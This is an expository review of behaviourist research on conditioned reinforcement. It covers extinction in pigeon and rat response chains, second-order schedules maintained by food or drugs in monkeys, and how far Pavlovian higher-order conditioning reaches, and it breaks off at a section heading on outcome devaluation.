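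An extinguished signal can affect the behavior that comes just before it. Behaviorist Book Club's *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice* describes a 1987 experiment in which Dunn, Williams and Royalty had pigeons choose between two keys. Once the birds had seen a signal in extinction, it quickly lost its power to reinforce the pecks that produced it. Those pecks came directly before the signal, as middle-link pecks do in a three-link chain. The result agrees with Bell and Williams, whose birds pecked faster in the initial link when the next signal became informative. However, a bird that chose a key only to get food would also avoid a signal that no longer led to food, so the choice result fits the guidance reading as well.

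### Declines that did not start at the end

Slezak looked for backward extinction in pigeons' observing pecks. These pecks showed the current link's color for five seconds but did not affect the free food. A peck in the terminal link produced the terminal signal, so under the value reading, the birds should stop looking at that signal first. Slezak stopped providing grain but still raised the empty feeder at the end of each chain. For each of the four birds, he measured how fast observing changed from session to session, relative to its rate before extinction.

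| Bird | Initial link | Middle link | Terminal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.43 |
| C4 | −0.32 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| D1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | +1.23 |
| D4 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

These are slopes of fitted lines, so −0.17 means a drop of about 17 percent of the original rate per session. Observing fell almost equally fast in the first two links. In the terminal link it rose in all four birds and stayed high in two. The lines fit the terminal-link data poorly for C4 and D4 because observing rose and then fell. When Slezak kept the grain but fed the birds an hour before each session, observing again declined equally fast, on average, in the first two links and least in the terminal link.

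The rise in observing during the terminal link is probably weak evidence about the signal's value. Before extinction, the birds looked at the terminal signal only once or twice per link, if at all, and usually within a second or so of its start. They then paced in front of the keys or, in one case, pecked at a corner of the box. Slezak suggests that free food had accidentally reinforced these habits. Once the food stopped, the habits may have faded and left the birds more time to look. The birds had also observed so little before extinction that there was not much room for a decline.

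The first two links avoid this problem, and neither showed any sign of backward extinction. But the key turned white again after each brief display of a color and was white at every change of link, so the birds never saw one color directly replace another in this part of the experiment. If signals gain value by being followed immediately by a better signal, they may have had little opportunity to gain it under Slezak's procedure.

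Bell, McDevitt and Goldenberg (2007), in *The Influence of Intertrial Interval Food on Extinction and Devaluation*, used ordinary pecking and a design like that of Williams, Ploog and Bell. The main difference was that pigeons received free grain halfway through the pause between chains, including during extinction. In most extinction experiments, the animal loses all its food in the box at once. According to Slezak, the free grain was meant to keep the general situation the same while removing only the food at the end of the chain.

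Pecking decreased but never extinguished. It fell equally in the initial and middle links in two conditions, and more in the initial link in a third. In this third condition, the earlier weakening of a terminal signal also affected pecking, but only in the initial link. If the loss of value had traveled back one signal at a time, it would have affected the middle link before the initial link.

Free grain still followed each chain after a delay, so the signals may have kept some of their value, which could explain why pecking continued. Grain before a chain could also have affected the initial link more than the others, since that link came soonest after the bird had eaten. Bell and colleagues conclude that the free grain influenced both the order of extinction and the effect of weakening a terminal signal.

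Slezak also describes a 1981 experiment in which Nevin, Mandell and Yarensky disrupted pigeons' pecking on two-link chains by feeding the birds beforehand or by offering food on another key. Pecking fell proportionally more in the initial link than in the terminal link. Because the signals were still paired with food, the experiment did not test backward extinction, but it does show that early links can be easier to disrupt for other reasons. This could hide a backward pattern when food stops.

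### Extinguishing a response or only its signal

The pigeons in all these experiments made the same response in every link. In *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) trained rats to make a different response in each link, so that one response could be extinguished without the other. A light near a lever signaled the first link, and a light near a hanging chain signaled the second. About four presses on the lever turned off the first light and turned on the second. About four pulls on the chain then produced a food pellet. Some rats had the hanging chain first and the lever second.

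After training, four groups of rats received different treatments over four days:

- One group saw the second light 30 times a day without food and could make both responses.
- Another saw the same light without food but could make only the second response.
- A third saw the light without food but could make neither response.
- A fourth stayed out of the box, and the experimenters only carried and handled them.

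Thrailkill and Bouton then turned on the first light and counted how often the animals made the first response. During this test, that response produced neither the second light nor food.

Rats that could make the second response during extinction made fewer first responses in the test, but only after the first five trials. Rats that had seen the light without being able to respond did not differ overall from rats that had only been handled, even though they had seen the light for longer than the rats that could respond. The comparison is clearest for the group that could make both responses. Rats that could make only the second response started the test at about the same level as the light-only group but declined faster.

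The light-only result does not rule out the value reading. The second light had appeared 120 times without food, so it should have become a much weaker reinforcer, but the test did not measure this because the first response no longer turned the light on. A response strengthened in training could keep its cached strength until the animal made it and met a different consequence. This account does not explain why extinguishing the second response weakened the first, since those rats had not experienced a new consequence of the first response either.

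General frustration could have reduced all of the rats' responding. To test this, Thrailkill and Bouton trained 32 other rats on two chains, each with its own pair of responses and both ending in the same kind of pellet. They then extinguished the second response of one chain. In the test, the rats made fewer first responses in that chain than in the other, where responding did not differ significantly from that of untreated rats. Frustration or a weakened memory of the pellet should have affected both chains. Thrailkill and Bouton propose that rats learn a direct association between the two responses, so that learning to withhold the second also weakens the first.

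They had earlier found that extinguishing the first response also weakened the second, again only if the rats could make the first response during extinction. This would not be expected if value passed back from food, because the second signal's pairing with the pellet was intact.

In *Associative Structures Underlying Discriminated Three-Response Behavior Chains*, Michaud (2021) tested how far the effect of extinguishing one response spreads through a three-response chain. Extinguishing the second response weakened the first, but extinguishing the third did not. Extinguishing either the first or the third weakened the second. Each response therefore seems to depend mainly on its immediate neighbors, with no special role for the response closest to food.

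This could explain why weakening a terminal signal had no effect two links back in the experiment by Williams, Ploog and Bell. A loss could still travel further if the animal kept performing the whole chain after the third response stopped working. The second response could weaken, and then the first. Michaud's experiments extinguished responses separately, so the loss had no time to spread this way.

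Practice can make an early response less dependent on the next one. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, found that extinguishing rats' second response weakened the first after moderate training but not after extended training. People who learned a single chain showed the same change, which Thrailkill and colleagues interpret as the development of habit. Among people who learned three chains, extinguishing the second response still weakened the first after extended training, so having several sequences to keep track of may prevent this change.

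### Recovery after extinction

A response that has stopped may still return without new training. Besides spontaneous recovery with the passage of time, experiments distinguish two ways in which this can happen:

- In renewal, the response returns when the setting changes, most often when the animal goes back to the place where it originally learned the response.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal meets the reward again, even if the reward no longer depends on responding. Experimenters also use the term when a reward-paired cue brings the response back.

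Renewal is well established for single responses. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press a lever in one setting and extinguished the pressing in another. Pressing recovered when the rats returned to the first setting. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* attributes this recovery to inhibition specific to the extinction setting.

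But the recovery can be small and brief. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) trained six rats to press in one box, then extinguished the pressing in a box with different lights, smells and walls. Five of the six pressed more in their first session back in the original box, but none exceeded a quarter of its trained rate. After two sessions, pressing was again at or below half a press per minute.

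For chains, the relevant setting can include the animal's own previous response. Trott (2016), in *Renewal of an Extinguished Behavior in the Context of a Preceding Response*, trained rats on two two-response chains and then extinguished each second response on its own. Each second response returned when the rat first made the response that had preceded it in training, but not when it first made the response from the other chain. Extinguishing the last step of a sequence on its own can therefore appear to work, but the step can return when the animal performs the sequence again.

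Chains also show spontaneous recovery. When Thrailkill and Bouton extinguished the second response, rats made more of these responses at the start of each session than at the end of the previous one, although this recovery shrank from session to session in the two-chain experiment. Both findings concern the recovery of responses and do not show whether a signal regains its ability to reinforce the response before it.

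The closest evidence on reinstatement comes from observing responses rather than chain schedules. In *Examining the Effects of Reinforcement Context on Relapse of Observing*, Thrailkill (2011) trained pigeons to peck one key for food and another to see signals that food was available. He extinguished both kinds of pecking by removing the food and the signals. Free food then had no systematic effect, but free presentations of the signals revived both kinds of pecking. The revival was greater where food had been more frequent in training.

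A conditioned reinforcer can thus bring back a response that used to produce it. But Thrailkill had removed the signals during extinction, so the birds had not seen them repeatedly without food, and the signals may have kept their value. They also revived food pecking more than observing, which suggests that they acted partly as cues that food was available again.

Cues that have been extinguished directly can recover as signals. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* describes earlier work in which rats again responded to a sound paired with alcohol or sucrose when they returned to the original setting. The experimenter presented the sound, so the rats did not have to work to produce it. None of these recovery experiments tested whether an extinguished cue could again strengthen a new response. Testing this would require extinguishing the cue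 in a second box and then running the new-response test in the first. Even then, the rats might press only because the first box made them expect food again.

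## Brief paired stimuli that sustain long sequences

In a long chain, the early colors are reliable signs that food is far off, which is probably one reason pigeons stop pecking at them. A second-order schedule can require just as much work, but it marks every completed stage with the same brief stimulus. If that stimulus also comes with the food at the end, animals will work an hour at a time for a single reward.

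### An hour of pecking for one meal

Kelleher (1966), in *Conditioned reinforcement in second-order schedules*, had pigeons complete fifteen 4-minute fixed intervals for each delivery of food. The peck that completed an interval turned on a light for 0.7 seconds. Only the fifteenth light came with food, so meals were at least an hour apart. In another version, the birds completed thirty 2-minute intervals, which also took at least an hour.

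A chain with the same intervals would have fifteen colors, each lasting at least four minutes, and a bird could learn that the third color means a wait of 52 minutes. In the second-order schedule, the light lasts less than a second, and the key then looks the same two minutes after a meal as two minutes before the next one. To know its place in the sequence, the bird would have to count lights or keep track of time over an hour.

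Kelleher compared three consequences for the peck that completed an interval:

| What the peck produced | Pecking within each interval |
|---|---|
| The brief light, every time, including with food | Slow at first, then faster and faster |
| No stimulus change, and food after the last interval | Fairly low and constant |
| A brief stimulus after every interval except the one that ended in food | Fairly low and constant |

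With the food-paired light, the birds pecked in each interval much as pigeons do on an ordinary fixed interval that ends in food. The stimulus in the last row marked almost as many intervals as the paired light but never came with food. With that stimulus, the birds pecked about as they did with no stimulus. Kelleher concluded that pairing with food had made the light an effective conditioned reinforcer, even though the birds got food so rarely.

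### Thousands of responses

A year earlier, Findley and Brady had published *Facilitation of large ratio performance by use of conditioned reinforcement*. Their chimpanzee made thousands of responses for each feeding, and it paused less when a light associated with feeding flashed at regular points in the sequence. The study used only one animal, but later experiments with monkeys produced sequences of similar length.

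*Behavior Maintained under Second-Order Schedules of Intravenous Morphine Injection* (Goldberg and Tang, 1977) reports experiments in which three squirrel monkeys and two rhesus monkeys pressed a key for intravenous morphine. Every 30th press changed the color of a light for two seconds. The first set of 30 presses completed after an hour also produced a series of morphine injections, after which the session ended. At the more effective doses, the monkeys averaged about one press per second, which comes to roughly 3,600 presses and 120 light changes before any morphine.

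Monkeys in earlier experiments had received morphine after every few presses and had seldom averaged more than 0.09 presses a second. Goldberg and Tang's monkeys pressed faster, but the brief light does not explain the whole difference. Morphine slows responding, and the earlier monkeys received it throughout the session, while Goldberg and Tang's received it only after they had finished responding. The experimenters had also built up to these sequences gradually, lengthening the interval from 5 minutes to 60 for the squirrel monkeys and raising the number of presses per light from 3 or 10 to 30 for the rhesus monkeys.

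Food, like drugs, can sustain long sequences. Another rhesus monkey saw a brief red light after every tenth press and received about 100 grams of food at the end of the hour. It also pressed close to once a second.

*Contributions to drug abuse research of Steven R. Goldberg's behavioral analysis* (Katz, 2015) describes an experiment in which a monkey made well over 600 responses in an hour for a single injection of cocaine into a muscle. In another experiment, from 1973, Goldberg varied the dose of cocaine for one monkey and the amount of food for a second, and the response rate changed little over a wide range of either. Katz takes this to mean that the size of the final reward mattered less under these schedules and the brief stimulus mattered more. Alternatively, all of these rewards may have been large enough to keep the monkeys working.

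### Removing the light or the reward

Goldberg and Tang removed the brief light from the sequence but still gave the same dose of morphine at the end. The squirrel monkeys' response rates fell markedly within two sessions. A rhesus monkey took four to eight sessions to slow down on a large dose. On a tenth of that dose, it did not press at all during the hour in some sessions. The monkey working for food slowed down too. When they restored the light, the high rates returned at once, except on the small dose, where the monkey first needed a few sessions with a lower requirement.

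The light also affected when the monkeys worked. One squirrel monkey took about 34 minutes to make the first quarter of its presses with the light. Without it, the monkey took about 49 minutes, so it made three-quarters of its presses in the last 11 minutes of the hour. For another monkey, the first quarter took about 19 minutes with the light and 27 without. The light mainly helped sustain pressing in the part of the sequence farthest from the reward, where chains tend to fail.

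The experimenters then did the reverse, keeping the light but replacing the morphine with saline. Responding fell to very low rates within five sessions and recovered within three sessions once the morphine returned. The long sequences therefore show how much behavior a cue can support, and how far from the reward, while the pairing continues, but not that a cue can keep its power without reward. Every ordinary session with the squirrel monkeys renewed the pairing, because the light accompanied each of the 15 closing injections.

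The monkeys' cue may not have been any less durable per presentation than the cue that had come with remifentanil, even though five sessions is shorter than the three weeks or so for which rats poked for that cue. A monkey still working at its full rate would see about 120 lights in its first session with saline, roughly as many unrewarded cues as the rats had earned by day 20.

Counting presentations is misleading here too. The monkeys were used to seeing more than a hundred lights without morphine in every session. The only change came at the end of the hour, when the injections contained no drug. By the fifth session, a monkey had received these drug-free injections only four or five times. It may have stopped responding because the light had lost its value over hundreds of presentations, or because it had learned from a handful of sessions that the hour no longer ended in morphine.

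One result is hard to explain if a brief stimulus simply takes on the attraction of a reward. Katz describes a 1975 experiment by Woods and colleagues with rhesus monkeys that were physically dependent on morphine. The monkeys first learned to avoid injections of naloxone, a drug that brings on withdrawal, but later worked to produce them. Every 30th response turned on a brief light, and every tenth light came with naloxone, so each injection took 300 responses. When the experimenters disconnected the pump, the monkeys soon stopped responding, so the injections had been maintaining the behavior. The dose was very low, and the monkeys' history of avoidance probably mattered a great deal. Still, an event that an animal has worked to avoid can later sustain a long sequence of responses with brief stimuli along the way.

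### Stimuli that never came with food

Removing the light deprives the animal of both a stimulus paired with the reward and any marker of the end of each stage. Goldberg and Tang recognized that they had not tested whether the pairing mattered. Kelleher had tested it and found that it did, but Stubbs (1971) challenged this conclusion in *Second-order schedules and the problem of conditioned reinforcement*. Stubbs put thirteen pigeons on a variety of second-order schedules and found that brief stimuli could produce similar patterns of pecking whether or not they also appeared with food.

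An unpaired stimulus could do this by marking the start of each interval. In a series of 4-minute intervals, food never comes in the four minutes after a flash, whatever the flash looks like. A bird that has learned this can pause after each flash and then peck faster as the four minutes run out. Its record would show the same acceleration that Kelleher found, even if the flash reinforced nothing. The flash would be a discriminative stimulus, and any noticeable event at the right moment would have the same effect.

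This explanation is hard to reconcile with Kelleher's own unpaired stimulus, which came at nearly all the same moments but left pecking flat. The two findings conflict, and later work did not clearly support either. According to Katz, paired and unpaired stimuli produced similar response rates in some of the experiments with food. *Effects of d-amphetamine on responding under second-order schedules of reinforcement* (Cohen, 1991) also found no consistent difference in pigeons' patterns of pecking between paired and unpaired stimuli.

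Katz reports two drug experiments from 1979 that included the missing control. The experimenters either removed the brief stimulus or replaced it with one that had never been paired with the drug. Both changes lowered response rates, but removing the stimulus lowered them more, so part of the effect came from pairing and part from having any regular stimulus. Much of the drop that Goldberg and Tang saw without the light could therefore be due to losing a regular stimulus rather than to losing one paired with the drug.

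### Separating a reinforcer from a marker

In *Separating the reinforcing and discriminative properties of brief-stimulus presentations in second-order schedules*, Cohen, Calisto and Lentz (1979) found that paired and unpaired stimuli both gave pecking a pattern, but only the paired stimuli maintained pecking that produced the stimulus alone. The timing of pecks is therefore a poor test of reinforcement, and it is better to test whether an animal will work for the stimulus when nothing else follows.

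I would expect this result if pairing a flash with food makes it a reinforcer, regular timing makes it a marker, and both happen in an ordinary second-order schedule. Stubbs would then be right that the patterns do not require conditioned reinforcement, and Kelleher that the paired light was a conditioned reinforcer. As in the new-response test, though, the pigeons may have pecked for the paired stimulus because they expected food.

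Another reply is based on the rate of pecking early in the sequence, when food is furthest away and a stimulus that only marks time should be least able to sustain pecking. Rose and Fantino (1978), in *Conditioned reinforcement and discrimination in second-order schedules*, found higher rates in the early intervals with a stimulus paired with food than with an unpaired stimulus or no stimulus.

However, their procedure could have confused the birds. Richards and Blackman describe it as similar to their own, in which the birds completed four intervals on one key and then pecked a second, lit key for food. In the paired condition, the second key also lit up briefly in the same color after each of the first three intervals. The birds pecked it then as well, although these pecks had no effect. In the unpaired condition, the brief light was a different color, and the birds did not peck at it.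 A pigeon that mistakes every brief light for the one that leads to food might start pecking sooner after a meal simply because it can't tell where it is in the sequence.

The position of the flash also matters. Richards and Blackman's three pigeons saw only unpaired flashes. When the flash appeared on the key they were pecking, their pauses after food were shorter than with no flash. When it appeared on the second key, this difference disappeared. Pauses after the flash itself were about the same length in both positions, however, so it still served as a marker. Rose and Fantino had shown their unpaired flash on the second key, where it seems to have little effect on the start of the sequence. Their comparison between paired and unpaired flashes is fair, because both appeared in the same place, but it may underestimate what an unpaired flash can do in an ordinary one-key schedule.

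### How a repeated flash may avoid the breakdown

Malagodi, DeWeese and Johnston (1973) compared chained, brief-stimulus and tandem versions of a second-order schedule. Early in the sequence, the food-paired brief stimulus was more effective than either the chain's lasting signals or no signals. This study is the most direct comparison of brief stimuli with the chains that break down in their first links, and it suggests that how the signals are arranged matters, as well as the distance to food.

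One difference is that a repeated flash may make it hard for pigeons to tell how far off food is. Squires and colleagues (1975) found evidence for this. Their pigeons, like Rose and Fantino's, tended to peck at the second key after intervals that never ended in food, and the experimenters used these pecks to measure how poorly the birds could tell where they were in the sequence. Kelleher and Fry's results with three-link chains also support this explanation, because varying the order of the colors removed the long pauses there too, even though each color stayed on for its whole link.

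The repeated flash is also directly related to food wherever it appears, unlike the early colors of a chain. The first flash in Kelleher's sequence looks exactly like the fifteenth, which accompanies food, so its connection to food doesn't depend on intermediate steps. Byrd's longer chains may have benefited similarly because their colors recurred.

Delay reduction, the idea that a signal is strong if it shortens the expected wait for food, gives the flash a small advantage. With fifteen 4-minute intervals, a bird that doesn't know its position in the sequence has an average wait of 30 minutes. When a flash comes, food may arrive with it, or 4, 8 or up to 56 minutes later, which averages 28 minutes. The flash shortens the expected wait by only two minutes. But in the matching chain, the second color signals a 56-minute wait, when the average over all fifteen colors is 32. The first color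 change therefore signals a longer wait than average, while the first flash signals a slightly shorter one. Two minutes in thirty is still very little to sustain so much pecking, so either the theory needs a different comparison or the occasional arrival of food right at the flash matters more than the average wait.

The learning rule from the first section does worse. With α at 0.1, the value of a flash that comes with food once in every fifteen presentations settles into a cycle, falling from about 0.13 just after food to about 0.03 just before the next food delivery as unrewarded flashes accumulate. Pecking should then be strongest at the start of the sequence and fade toward the end.

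Goldberg and Tang's monkeys, by contrast, paused longest after the brief lights at the start of the hour, and their pauses got shorter as the hour went on. Evidently they could tell roughly how long they had been working, even without a color to mark the time. The repeated light greatly reduced the weak responding at the start of a long sequence but did not eliminate it.

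## How far Pavlovian conditioning passes from cue to cue

The early colors of a chain, unlike the brief lights in second-order schedules, have to get their strength from other cues. This transfer is easier to study in Pavlovian conditioning, where cues and rewards arrive regardless of what the animal does. The experimenter measures the response a cue provokes, such as salivation or a visit to the food tray.

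The basic procedure is second-order conditioning, the simplest kind of higher-order conditioning. (It has nothing to do with second-order schedules.) It has three stages:

1. A light comes on before food until the rat responds to the light.
2. A tone sounds before the light, and no food follows.
3. The experimenter sounds the tone alone and measures the response.

The light is the first-order cue and the tone is the second-order cue. If a buzzer then came before the tone, it would be a third-order cue.

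### Learning from a cue that is losing its value

In the second stage, each pairing of the tone and light without food can condition the tone, but it is also an extinction trial for the light, on which that conditioning depends.

The learning rule from the first section shows how this limits the tone. *SSCC TD* explains that the rule in its original form can't produce second-order conditioning, because it updates values only from reward, and the second stage has none. We therefore update the tone's value from the light's current value, as we did with the colors of a chain. The light's value starts at 1, and α is 0.2.

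| Tone–light trials without food | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The tone's strength peaks at 0.41, and further training weakens it. Slower learning doesn't help much, because the light loses strength more slowly but the tone also gains it more slowly. With α at 0.1, the peak is 0.39. If the experimenter stops at the tone's peak and uses the tone to train a buzzer, the buzzer peaks at 41 percent of 0.41, or about 0.17. A fourth-order cue would reach only 0.07.

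To keep the light from losing its value, experimenters can continue to pair it with food on separate trials. This version of the rule then predicts that the tone's value will eventually match the light's. But the animal now gets food when the light comes alone and no food when the tone comes first, so the tone is a reliable sign that the light will not bring food. A cue that signals the absence of an expected reward is called a conditioned inhibitor, and this procedure is almost the same as the standard way to make one.

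Animals seem to show both second-order conditioning and conditioned inhibition, usually in that order. Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition in Different Moments of the Same Training*, gave rats a mix of trials that paired a first-order cue with food and trials that paired a second-order cue with the first-order cue, without food. Second-order conditioning was most likely early in training, when most trials were rewarded, and inhibition was most likely late in training, when most were not. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, describe a fear experiment in which 20 simultaneous pairings of the two cues already favored inhibition. After 100 pairings, the second-order cue was an inhibitor whether it came with the first-order cue or before it.

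### Pavlov's second and third orders

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, reports an experiment by his colleague Frolov with a dog that already salivated to a metronome that had been paired with food. Frolov held a black square in front of the dog for 10 seconds, waited 15 seconds and then started the metronome, without giving food. The square had no effect on salivation at first, but on its tenth presentation the dog produced five and a half drops of saliva before the metronome started. Pavlov thought the gap between the cue and the metronome was essential, and that it had to be at least 10 seconds for a cue of medium strength.

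Pavlov's laboratory could not establish third-order conditioning with food, but it succeeded in an experiment by Foursikov that used electric shock to a dog's front paw. A touch on the hind paw became the first-order cue, the sound of bubbling water the second, and a tone the third. The dog's defensive reaction became weaker and slower to start at each step. Many attempts to add a fourth cue failed.

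These demonstrations used individual dogs, and Pavlov described even the second-order responses as "in most cases very weak" (quoted in Honey and Dwyer, 2021, *Higher-Order Conditioning*).

Slow extinction of fear could explain the difference between food and shock. If a shock cue gains value at a rate of 0.2 but loses it at only 0.1, each new cue peaks at about 54 percent of the value of the one before, instead of 41 percent. The third-order cue reaches 0.29 and the fourth-order cue 0.16. If an animal needs a value of about 0.2 to respond visibly, conditioning would reach the second order with food and the third with shock, as Pavlov found. These rates are invented, though, and shock may have been the stronger event.

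Extinction is also unlikely to be the only cause of the limit. Foursikov maintained all three reflexes for more than a year "by means of appropriate reinforcement", which presumably included giving the shock again after the touch. The dog's responses therefore show how far conditioning could pass while the original reflex was maintained, but provide little evidence of how long a third-order cue would last without shock. Since the fourth cue failed even with this reinforcement, inhibition or the weakness of the third cue probably contributed.

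Later work does not extend the limit. In *Basic Laws of Learning*, an index of conditioning findings, Logan (2000) calls third-order conditioning difficult and higher orders improbable. The index lists only one attempt at third-order conditioning, by Murphy and a colleague in 1957. It succeeded with one subject in five, and only half the subjects had learned at the second order. Logan does not report whether the first-order cue was still paired with its original outcome.

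We cannot infer from Pavlov's limit how long a chain schedule can be, because every completed run of a chain ends in food. The last color is therefore never extinguished, and the early colors signal only that food is some way off, not that it will be omitted.

### Rizley, Holland and Rescorla

Second-order conditioning had a poor reputation after Pavlov, partly because it seemed weak. Robert Rescorla's laboratory showed in the 1970s that it could be strong. *Pavlovian Second-Order Conditioning* (Rescorla, 1980) describes the first of these experiments, which Rescorla published with Ross Rizley in 1972. Rats pressed a lever for food, and the experimenters measured fear by how much a cue reduced the pressing. A light came before a foot shock eight times. Then a tone came before the light six times, without shock. By the sixth pairing, the tone almost completely stopped the pressing.

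Two other groups showed much less fear of the tone. One had the light paired with shock but received the tone and light separately, while the other had the tone paired with the light but had received the light and shock separately. The second group still showed a little fear, so the light may have been slightly unpleasant to begin with.

In a further experiment, Rizley and Rescorla tested whether the second-order cue's effect still depended on the first-order cue. This time the tone was the first-order cue and the light the second-order cue. They presented the tone alone until it no longer reduced pressing, and the light still reduced pressing afterward.

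Holland and Rescorla found the same pattern with food in 1975, using the activity of hungry rats as their measure. In one experiment, they paired a light, the first-order cue, with two food pellets 84 times, and a click, the second-order cue, with the light 16 times. In the study that tested whether responding to the second-order cue was independent of the first-order cue, the rats had 40 second-order pairings over four days. Extinguishing the first-order cue did not reduce responding to the second-order cue. Making the food unattractive reduced responding to the first-order cue but not to the second.

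Responses to a second-order cue also remain independent of the original outcome when that outcome gets worse. According to Logan, Rescorla gave rats a stronger shock after conditioning, and this increased their fear of the first-order cue but not of the second-order cue.

We would expect this if the second-order cue has a cached value. In the table above, the tone's value reaches 0.41 by learning from the light, and nothing that later happens to the light changes that value unless the tone and light are paired again. An animal that thought ahead from tone to light to food should have stopped responding to the tone as soon as either later step failed.

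Rats can apparently learn such a sequence, because they act as if they have learned it when the first two stages are reversed. In this procedure, called sensory preconditioning, the tone precedes the light while both are still neutral, and the light is paired with food afterward. The rats then respond to the tone, but Gostolupce and colleagues report that they respond less if the experimenter extinguishes responding to the light or devalues the food. What the rats learn about the tone seems to depend on whether the light was already important when the two were first paired.

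A second-order cue seems to acquire something quite general from the cue it is paired with. Rats typically jerk their heads at a sound that signals food and rear up at a light that does. Holland found that a sound paired with such a light mostly produced head jerks, so the rats had not just transferred their response from the light to the sound. Gostolupce and colleagues conclude that the second-order cue usually becomes linked to a motivational state, such as the excitement that comes with expecting food. Some detail about the reward is lost. In an experiment by Stanhope that Honey and Dwyer describe, pigeons pecked harder at a key light that signaled food than at one that signaled water, but they pecked equally hard at the second-order cues paired with those lights.

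### When the second-order cue depends on the first

The clearest exception comes from pigeons. In *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck*, Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977) lit a key white for six seconds before grain, 600 times over 20 days. They then showed a blue light before the white one, ten times a session for four sessions. On the days between, they again paired the white light with grain, which maintained the first-order conditioning. The birds came to peck at blue almost as quickly as they had learned to peck at white, although grain never followed blue. Three of the 22 birds trained this way seemed to treat blue as a sign of no food instead.

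In this case, extinguishing white sharply reduced pecking at blue. The two cues were both lights, so the birds might have just confused them. Rashotte and colleagues therefore used a tone as the first-order cue for other birds, which had to peck during it to get grain. The results for three groups of five pigeons were:

| First-order cue | Treatment before the test | Blue lights that drew a peck |
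|---|---|---|
| Tone | Grain continued | 60% |
| Tone | Extinguished | 24% |
| White light | Extinguished | 8% |

A bird is unlikely to confuse a tone with a blue light, so the second-order cue did seem to depend on the first.

Rashotte and colleagues suggest that the rats in the earlier experiments may not have had enough extinction. Each pigeon received extinction trials until it had almost stopped responding to the first-order cue, whereas the rats all received a fixed number. A cue that no longer provokes a response can also have some strength left. When Holland and Rescorla paired an extinguished first-order cue with a new cue, the new one seemed to gain a little strength. This makes the extinction results less convincing as evidence of independence, but it does not explain the results with devalued food or stronger shock, where the first-order response changed and the second-order response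 did not.

When Rescorla presented the two cues at the same time instead of one after the other in 1982, extinguishing the first-order cue weakened the second-order cue. Logan notes that this happened only when the first-order cue had received little original training. This weakening is also more likely when both cues are sounds or both are lights.

None of these conditions covers every case. The pigeons had extensive training with sequential cues, which should have favored independence, but their pecking still depended on the first-order cue. Results in people are mixed too. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* describes one experiment in which extinguishing the first-order cue did not affect judgments about the second-order cue, and another in which it weakened second-order conditioning even though the cues came in sequence.

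The same animal can show both patterns. Gostolupce and colleagues reported that in rats with a light as the first-order cue and a sound as the second-order cue, extinguishing the response to the light eliminated rearing to the sound but left head jerks and visits to the food tray intact. A second-order cue may therefore be linked to both the first-order cue and a motivational state, and the result depends partly on which response the experimenter measures.

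### Short reach and loose ties

A cue two steps from food can be less sensitive to the loss of that food than a cue directly before it. The training procedure could explain this, as well as why conditioning passes only a short way from cue to cue. The tone never comes in a sequence that ends in food, so it has little opportunity to gain strength or to become a sign of that particular food.

Holland tested something close to this in 1980 by adding food to the end of the tone–light sequence for some rats. These rats responded more to the tone during training than rats that received the sequence without food. But when Holland tested the rats after they had eaten their fill, the tone that had come before food drew less responding. Food at the end of the sequence seems to have made the tone a stronger signal but tied it more closely to the food. An early signal in a chain gets the same kind of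 training, so findings of independence in second-order conditioning may not apply to it. Williams, Ploog and Bell's pigeons kept pecking in the initial link after the terminal signal had lost its food, but that could have causes other than independence.

Even if a tone keeps its strength after the light is extinguished, it will still weaken when it sounds repeatedly with nothing after it. This may have happened with Rashotte's pigeons. After the white light was paired with grain again, pecking at white fully recovered, but pecking at blue did not. Rashotte and colleagues think that presenting blue without reward in the first test may have directly extinguished the response to it.

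### Responding to a cue and working for it

So far, these experiments have measured what an animal does when a cue appears. An animal might become active during a tone, or fear it, but neither response shows what the animal would do to produce the tone.

*Preconditioned cues have no value* compared the two measures directly. In one experiment, 15 rats heard one sound followed by sucrose 48 times, then heard a second sound followed by the first sound, without sucrose, 12 times. The rats later pressed a lever for the second-order sound at about the same rate as for the sound paired with sucrose. The evidence for the second-order sound alone is weaker than this suggests, because the statistical test combined the two sounds and found no significant difference between them.

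In the other experiment, 22 rats received the same pairings in the opposite order, which made the first sound a preconditioned cue. The rats visited the food tray when they heard this cue, so they seemed to expect sucrose. They pressed no more for it than for a control sound, though they did press for the sound that had been paired directly with sucrose.

A response to a cue therefore does not show that the cue would reinforce an action. The result is also a problem for the guidance reading, because the rats seemed to expect food after the preconditioned sound but did not press more to hear it. Perhaps the expectation was too weak to make pressing worthwhile, although the rats' visits to the tray did not suggest this.

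Rashotte and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some apparent conditioned reinforcement is second-order conditioning. If pecking a key produces a food-paired tone, the bird sees the key just before it hears the tone. The key could then become a second-order cue and attract pecks, even if the tone does not reinforce pecking. A rat could approach a lever that produces a tone for the same reason. Second-order conditioning less easily explains why Bejarano and Hackenberg's pigeons learned to pause longer when pauses produced the next signal.

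Experiments have so far shown that second-order cues are independent for responses that the cues provoke. Rigoli interprets this independence as a sign that the cues have become rewards in themselves, but points out that nobody has devalued the food and then tested whether an animal will still work for a second-order cue. The pressing in the 15-rat experiment does not settle this question, because both cues were sounds, and in that arrangement the second cue often still depends on the first.

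## Actions and cues that survive the devaluation of their outcome

The new-response test alone cannot show whether a rat works for a cue only because it expects food, so some experimenters first make the food unattractive.

In outcome devaluation, psychologists usually let the animal eat its fill of the food, or let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes illness. The animal stops wanting the food, without being given any reason to think that the food has stopped coming. In extinction, the food stops coming while the animal still wants it.

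### Why the test leaves out the food

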